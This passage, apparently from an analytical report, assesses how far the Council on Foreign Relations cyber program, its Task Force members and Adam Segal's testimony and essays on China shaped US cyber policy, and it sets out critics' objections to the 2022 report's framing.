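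That shift resembles one of the 2022 panel's proposals. The panel wanted incentives for internet and cloud providers to remove malicious activity from their networks, and complained that cloud providers faced too little liability. Knake is also a link between the two texts. In the acknowledgments of the Council's report, Segal and his deputy Gordon Goldstein wrote that Knake's ideas were "evident in the final product". But Knake had been in the White House for five months by then. He may have held the same views in both jobs, in which case neither text was the source of the other. Cyberattacks were also pushing policy in the same direction. The Record traced the strategy's momentum to the SolarWinds hack of 2020, which reached government networks, and to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused gasoline shortages.

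Stewart, now Camille Stewart Gloster, joined the government just after the report came out. The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Camille Stewart Gloster as Deputy* (2022) announced on July 25, 2022, that she would be in charge of technology and ecosystem security. Axios' *White House cyber office taps Google exec* (2022) reported that she had been Google's global head of product security strategy and would probably lead work on a national strategy for cyber education and the workforce. The panel had also warned of a shortage of cyber workers, but Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, had promised the workforce strategy before she started.

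Stewart Gloster's own experience is enough to explain her appointment. FedScoop's *Camille Stewart Gloster* records that she had advised the Department of Homeland Security on international cyber policy under Obama. She was one of twenty-five Task Force members and never worked for the program, so her later work in government is very weak evidence of the program's influence.

### What a career move can show

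Moving into government gave Segal a chance to shape decisions by drafting official text, which he could not have done from CFR. It is much harder to show that he brought the program's ideas with him, because administrations tend to hire people whose views they already like. When an official's old report matches a new policy, the administration may have appointed the official because it already agreed with the report.

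People at this level also often have connections to CFR. The White House notice that announced Knake's post also announced Neal Higgins, who came from the CIA and had once been an editor at *Foreign Affairs*. A loose count would include Higgins as another CFR recruit, although nothing ties him to the cyber program. A third person in the notice, Kemba Walden, came from Microsoft. The office was hiring from several places at once, including think tanks.

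People also moved from government to the program, which further complicates judging its influence. Karen Kornbluh was US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, before becoming CFR's senior fellow for digital policy. In *Karen Kornbluh Joins Net Politics*, Segal credited her with leading the development of the first global principles for internet policymaking at the OECD. At CFR she held roundtables on digital policy and wrote for the program's blog. If a former official at a think tank recommends policies she worked on in office, and the government later adopts them, the government may only be continuing its own policy.

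The clearest signs of influence from the four people from the Task Force are Fick's sentence about norms and Segal's approach to undecided countries, both of which concern how American diplomats described the problem. Having Fick and Segal at the State Department did not advance the proposals that needed agreement from Congress, the trade negotiators or the Pentagon.

### The cyber bureau since 2025

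Fick stepped down at the start of the second Trump administration, and the ambassador's post was then vacant for more than a year and a half. When he took office in 2022, Axios warned that nothing prevented a new administration from dismantling the bureau, as the first Trump administration had done with the earlier cyber office. In the 2025 reorganization, the department kept the bureau but cut its staff and divided its work among three entities, including the new Bureau of Emerging Threats, according to Matishak (2026) in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*.

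The division defeated one of the bureau's main purposes. In 2022 a department spokesperson told Axios that putting security, digital freedom and communications policy together strengthened the American position on issues that cut across all three. The 2024 strategy relied on the same idea, since it covered subjects from undersea cables to AI and norms. The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Budget Problem* warned that the reorganization risked making the department's cyber work less effective.

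In March 2026 Adam Cassady became the nominee for ambassador. He was deputy administrator of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission. His superior, Roth, called him a "tireless champion of America First technology leadership" in *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth on the Nomination of Adam Cassady* (2026). The Senate confirmed him on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on more than seventy nominees, so the margin is a poor guide to what senators thought of him.

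Some of the older vocabulary remained in use after the change of administration. At his hearing in April, Cassady spoke of working with trusted partners committed to "secure, resilient and open digital ecosystems", nearly the same words as the first goal of the 2024 strategy. Those three adjectives were also in the title of the 2013 report, but they are too common in this field to trace to any one author. Matishak thought it was unclear how much influence Cassady would have in the reduced post. Cassady told senators he did not yet have a strong view on whether the United States should send advanced chips to China.

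## Testimony and essays on China, and the criticism of their framing

Segal has also written about China under his own name, in testimony to Congress and in essays. These texts are better evidence of the program's views than the Task Force reports, because no panel had to agree on the wording. The testimony can make the program seem more focused on China than it is, though, because the committee chooses the subject of the hearing.

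### Chinese investment and AI

In December 2017 a House subcommittee was considering changes to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. The House Financial Services Committee (2017) listed Segal as a witness alongside former Pentagon and Treasury officials.

In *Chinese Technology Development and Acquisition Strategy and the U.S Response*, Segal (2017) described several ways American technology reached China. Purchases of whole companies were the most visible, and the US government had begun to stop them. That September, President Trump had blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. Chinese investors also bought small stakes in start-ups. The state-backed Haiyin Capital had a minority stake in Neurala, an American company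 developing AI for cars, robots and drones. Neurala's chief executive had earlier talked to the US Air Force about a partnership and grown frustrated by the slow pace. China also obtained technology through theft and from foreign companies that handed it over in return for access to the Chinese market.

AI made all this harder to control because much of it has both civilian and military uses. Segal told the subcommittee that the technology in a self-driving car probably differed very little from that in a self-driving tank. He thought China still trailed the United States in top AI research and patents, but had huge data sets, little concern for privacy and strong government support.

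He did not want the United States to close itself off in response. By his figures, nearly 40 percent of China's science and engineering papers in international journals had American coauthors, so cutting ties could damage American research too. If Washington acted alone, China could turn to other countries with strong AI research, such as Britain, Canada and Israel. He wanted controls only on technologies that threatened the American military edge, and wanted allies to agree on the list. He regarded CFIUS reform as a small part of an answer that also included trade pressure against forced technology transfer and better funding for science.

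Congress expanded CFIUS's powers in August 2018 through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. FindKnowDo's *House Subcommittee Examines CFIUS, New Bipartisan Legislation Would Expand Authority* shows that members had introduced the bill by the time of the hearing, and that it already covered minority stakes, joint ventures and land near military sites. Segal's examples therefore supported a change that others had drafted.

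### "When China Rules the Web"

In his essay *When China Rules the Web* (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2018), Segal argued that the United States had ceded leadership in cyberspace to China.

He began with the four aims of Xi Jinping's government: an internet that helped the economy grow without letting opponents organize, less dependence on foreign suppliers, better defenses against cyberattacks, and wider acceptance of cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state should control the internet within its borders. These aims reinforced one another. Snowden's disclosures, for example, strengthened Chinese officials' belief that relying on American technology companies was a security risk.

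Segal then gave mixed evidence on whether China could achieve these aims. Chinese censors had become skilled at controlling social media, and new rules required companies to store data in China. But China imported $228 billion worth of chips in 2016, more than 90 percent of what it used. The telecommunications company ZTE had to cease major operations in 2018 when American sanctions cut it off from its suppliers. China was doing better in 5G mobile networks. Huawei sent twice as many representatives as any other company to the 2016 meeting in Vienna that defined the specifications. Segal quoted a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former chair of Google, that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. Segal was more cautious, calling the Chinese government's AI plan "more a wish list than a concrete strategy".

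Segal finally extended his argument beyond China. Chinese companies were laying cables and building mobile networks and data centers abroad, and ZTE operated in more than fifty of the sixty-four countries along the route of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of foreign infrastructure projects. Segal expected this to strengthen an existing tendency among developing countries, especially authoritarian ones, to favor a closed internet. He also expected Beijing to gain the economic and intelligence benefits that had once gone to Washington as Chinese companies supplied more of the world's equipment.

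This step is the weakest part of the argument because Segal's evidence shows only that China could help governments that already wanted more control, not that it made them want it. He acknowledged that the companies were focused on profit and that Beijing had not always managed to turn their business into political influence. He also wrote that governments tightening their internet rules were pursuing their own ends.

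His recommendations were less combative than the title. He wanted Washington to offer developing countries a positive vision of the internet and to join its allies in pressing China to open its market. He also wanted the United States and China to work together on global standards for government technology purchases, supply-chain security and inspections of communications equipment. He thought these efforts would shape the trend toward a more Chinese internet but not reverse it.

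The essay reached readers beyond foreign policy specialists when Axios' *China's plan to control the future of the internet* (2018) repeated Segal's warning that Beijing had "a good chance of succeeding". In a Council on Foreign Relations post promoting the essay, Segal described Russian hackers as the immediate danger and China as the "more decisive, long-term threat". But he did not think the United States could win by outspending China. In Carnegie Council's *A U.S.-China Tech Cold War?* (2019), he said Americans would never beat China on scale and would have to cooperate with Europeans and others on science.

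### From a hearing to a law

Segal has also testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to hold hearings and send it recommendations. In *Chinese Technology Policy and American Innovation*, an early statement to the commission, he argued that the United States had to push back against China's technology policies even though their long-term effect was uncertain. He wrote another statement, on China's cyber governance, for a hearing planned for March 2020. The pandemic forced the commission to postpone the hearing and rely on written testimony, as the commission explained in *A 'China Model?'* (2020). That year's annual report drew on the testimony, according to the commission's *The China Model* (2020).

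His appearance on February 17, 2022, is a better test of influence, because the commission made recommendations on the same subject nine months later and Congress then passed a related law.

In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Segal (2022) told the commission that almost a decade of talks, indictments and public blame had failed to change Chinese behavior. The 2015 agreement against commercial hacking seemed to work at first. The security company FireEye counted sixty intrusions by China-based groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline appeared to have begun before the agreement, and by 2018 the hacking was clearly back. Segal suggested that Beijing may always have meant to continue, and used the pause to move the work from the army to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Alternatively, he said, Beijing may have decided that it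 had little to gain from keeping its promise once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and technology restrictions.

Segal expected little from further diplomacy on commercial spying. He recommended disrupting the hackers' operations, penalizing the companies and people who benefited from stolen secrets, and improving American defenses. He also wanted American and Chinese cyber operators to talk directly about their operations and doctrine, and to agree on whom to contact in a crisis. In earlier talks, the Chinese army had sent officers from its foreign affairs office instead of its cyber forces.

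Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that he told the hearing sanctions and export controls alone would not necessarily degrade China's cyber abilities.

The commission sent its annual report, *2022 Report to Congress* (2022), to Congress on November 15, 2022. The chapter on hacking, *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), cites Segal six times in its section on internet governance. One of these citations qualifies his 2018 essay, which pointed to the chief executives of Apple and Google attending the World Internet Conference, China's annual event to promote its ideas on governing the internet. By 2022 he thought the conference had lost prestige, and most foreign technology companies were sending the heads of their China offices instead.

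The commission made four recommendations in the chapter. The table compares them with Segal's proposals.

| Segal, February 2022 | US-China Commission, November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Sanction companies, universities and people who benefit from cyber theft | Ban financial transactions with Chinese entities involved in state-sponsored cyber theft or spying, and allow a ban on investment in listed firms that benefited from stolen technology |
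| Bar technology exports to companies that benefit | Allow the Commerce Department to deny export licenses to the listed firms for a rolling five years |
| Help small technology companies defend themselves | Help small and medium-sized operators of critical infrastructure pay for new security requirements |
| Hold direct talks between cyber operators | No recommendation |

The commission also wanted a catalog of Chinese surveillance equipment used by state and local governments, which Segal had not proposed. It followed him most closely on penalties and left out the talks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes the commission as generally hardline on China, so the commission would probably have favored penalties even without Segal's testimony. Other witnesses also wanted tougher measures. Delaney's *US must get tough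 on fighting Chinese cyber espionage* reports that Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called existing sanctions inadequate.

On January 5, 2023, President Biden signed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. Congress Docket, a bill-tracking website, summarizes it as imposing sanctions on foreigners who knowingly took part in, assisted or "benefited from" serious thefts of American trade secrets. Segal had also wanted to penalize those who benefited. But the law is not limited to China or to hacking, and senators had introduced the bill in April 2021, ten months before he testified.

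Others had been asking for such penalties for years. The IP Commission (2023), a private group led by the former intelligence director Dennis Blair, welcomed the law as achieving its own longstanding recommendation. Segal had cited the group's estimate of losses from theft in his 2017 testimony. Since 2015, an executive order by President Obama had allowed sanctions on those who profited from cyber theft, as Segal told the commission, so he was asking the government to use a power it largely had.

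The government took three years to use the new law. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) dates its first use to February 24, 2026, when the State Department penalized Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, along with his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Neither company was Chinese. Reuters (2026) reported that the Treasury acted the same day against four people and three entities over the acquisition and distribution of harmful cyber tools.

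CISTEC (2022), a Japanese organization concerned with trade controls, observed that many of the commission's recommendations take effect after a delay. Testifying before the commission is therefore a promising way to reach Congress, but there is no sign that Segal's testimony led to this law.

### The case against the 2022 report

*In Defense of the Global, Open Internet* (Pielemeier and Riley, 2022) made the most detailed criticism of the program's framing. It objected to the 2022 panel's finding that the era of the global internet was over. Jason Pielemeier ran the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, and Chris Riley was a researcher and former policy director at the browser maker Mozilla. Both had worked on internet freedom at the State Department. They knew the subject well, but they also had a stake in it, because the panel had judged a policy they helped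 carry out to be a failure.

Critics argued that a coalition of "allies and friends" would divide the world into friends and enemies. They expected disputes over membership and pointed to the contested guest list for President Biden's 2021 Summit for Democracy. The comparison is a little unfair, because the panel did not require members to be democracies. But someone would still have to decide whose internet rules were good enough, and China and Russia would almost certainly fail. The panel was willing to deal with both countries and proposed talks on keeping cyber operations away from nuclear command systems, but those talks were meant to prevent a war and would do nothing to open up the internet in either country.

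A related charge was that dividing countries in this way would support cyber sovereignty. The coalition's trade rules would have worked against that doctrine by stopping members from forcing companies to store data locally for protectionist reasons. Pielemeier and Riley were more worried that the United States would lend legitimacy to existing national firewalls if it gave up on a global internet and treated national divisions as permanent. This was a prediction, made seven weeks after the report came out, and they gave no example of a government using the report this way.

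They also predicted that an American policy built on division was as likely to push undecided countries toward a controlled internet as toward an open one. They feared that a focus on adversaries would take money and attention from countries whose only offer of better infrastructure came from China. They overlooked the panel's offers of market access and more cyber aid. In 2018, Segal had himself called for a positive offer to developing countries. But the trade agreement behind the panel's offer never came about, so the offer's appeal to these countries was never tested.

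Pielemeier and Riley's criticism of who wrote the report was better supported. They said no civil society or digital rights activists took part, and they thought this explained why the panel treated online repression mainly as a tool of states. The member list in the Council on Foreign Relations report largely bears them out, since business people and academics dominate it. Samantha Ravich came from a nongovernmental group, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, but it works on national security. In his own account of the report, Segal cited the rights group Access Now's count of 182 internet shutdowns in 34 countries in 2021, compared with 196 in 25 countries in 2018, but using activists' figures did not give them a say in the report's conclusions.

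Their absence matters because the panel's plan offered little to people living under repressive governments outside the coalition. A trade agreement between Japan and the United States would not help a journalist in Iran get around a government filter. Pielemeier and Riley wanted Washington to keep investing in internet freedom for these people. They also wanted it to keep the internet whole, even under pressure. When Ukraine asked ICANN to disconnect Russia from the internet, they thought Russia should, on balance, stay connected.

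The critics conceded, however, that the panel's specific proposals were compatible with internet freedom, and that many would be the same under either goal. They also agreed with the panel that the United States needed stronger privacy rules and better cyber defenses. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about what goal the United States should declare. The government ended up closer to the critics on that point, since the State Department's 2024 strategy kept the goal of an open internet.

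Techdirt's *Can We Save A Truly Global Internet?*, published a week after the critique, agreed with Pielemeier and Riley and quoted them at length. It went further and accused CFR of arguing for "effectively walling up the internet", which it said was exactly what China and Russia wanted. That overstates the case, because the panel thought other governments had already put up the walls, and it wanted to keep data moving among as many countries as possible. Techdirt also attributed the panel's position to CFR. The panel largely shared Techdirt's complaint that European regulation was fragmenting the internet.

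### Why China loomed larger, and what rivals still share

Three weeks before the critique appeared, Segal explained why China looked like a wider threat in 2022 than in 2013. In 2013 the panel worried mainly about commercial spying, censorship and barriers to American companies in China. Even then, Segal called China a big challenge, though not the only one, in the title of a post about the report. By 2022 China was also selling 5G equipment around the world, competing in AI and quantum computing, and sending more people to the bodies that set technical standards. It had begun to export its methods of internet control, and TikTok had become one of the world's most popular social media platforms.

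This list explains the change, but it mixes different kinds of threat. Commercial hacking breaks a promise China made in 2015, while sending more engineers to standards meetings is within the rules, and American companies do it too. Success in AI or social media can create security risks, but it is also ordinary competition. Grouping these together makes it easier to see everything China does online as part of one contest, which is close to what Pielemeier and Riley objected to.

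Joseph Nye, a member of the panel, made a milder version of the same point in an additional view published with the report by the Council on Foreign Relations. He accepted that the open global internet might be over, but wrote that states still had an interest in coordinating, "even among adversaries", and that the United States and its adversaries had agreed on rules of the road even at the height of the Cold War. He expected norms to come from self-interest and prudence rather than good will, so his case did not depend on trusting Beijing. Guillermo Christensen and Amy Zegart joined his additional view.

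Christensen also joined Neal Pollard's additional view, which leaned toward the opposite position. Pollard considered cybercrime a national security threat, although he thought most of it did not yet threaten a country's territory or political system. He reasoned that a fragmented internet let hostile governments refuse to cooperate against criminals, and he compared the growth of cybercrime to that of international terrorism.
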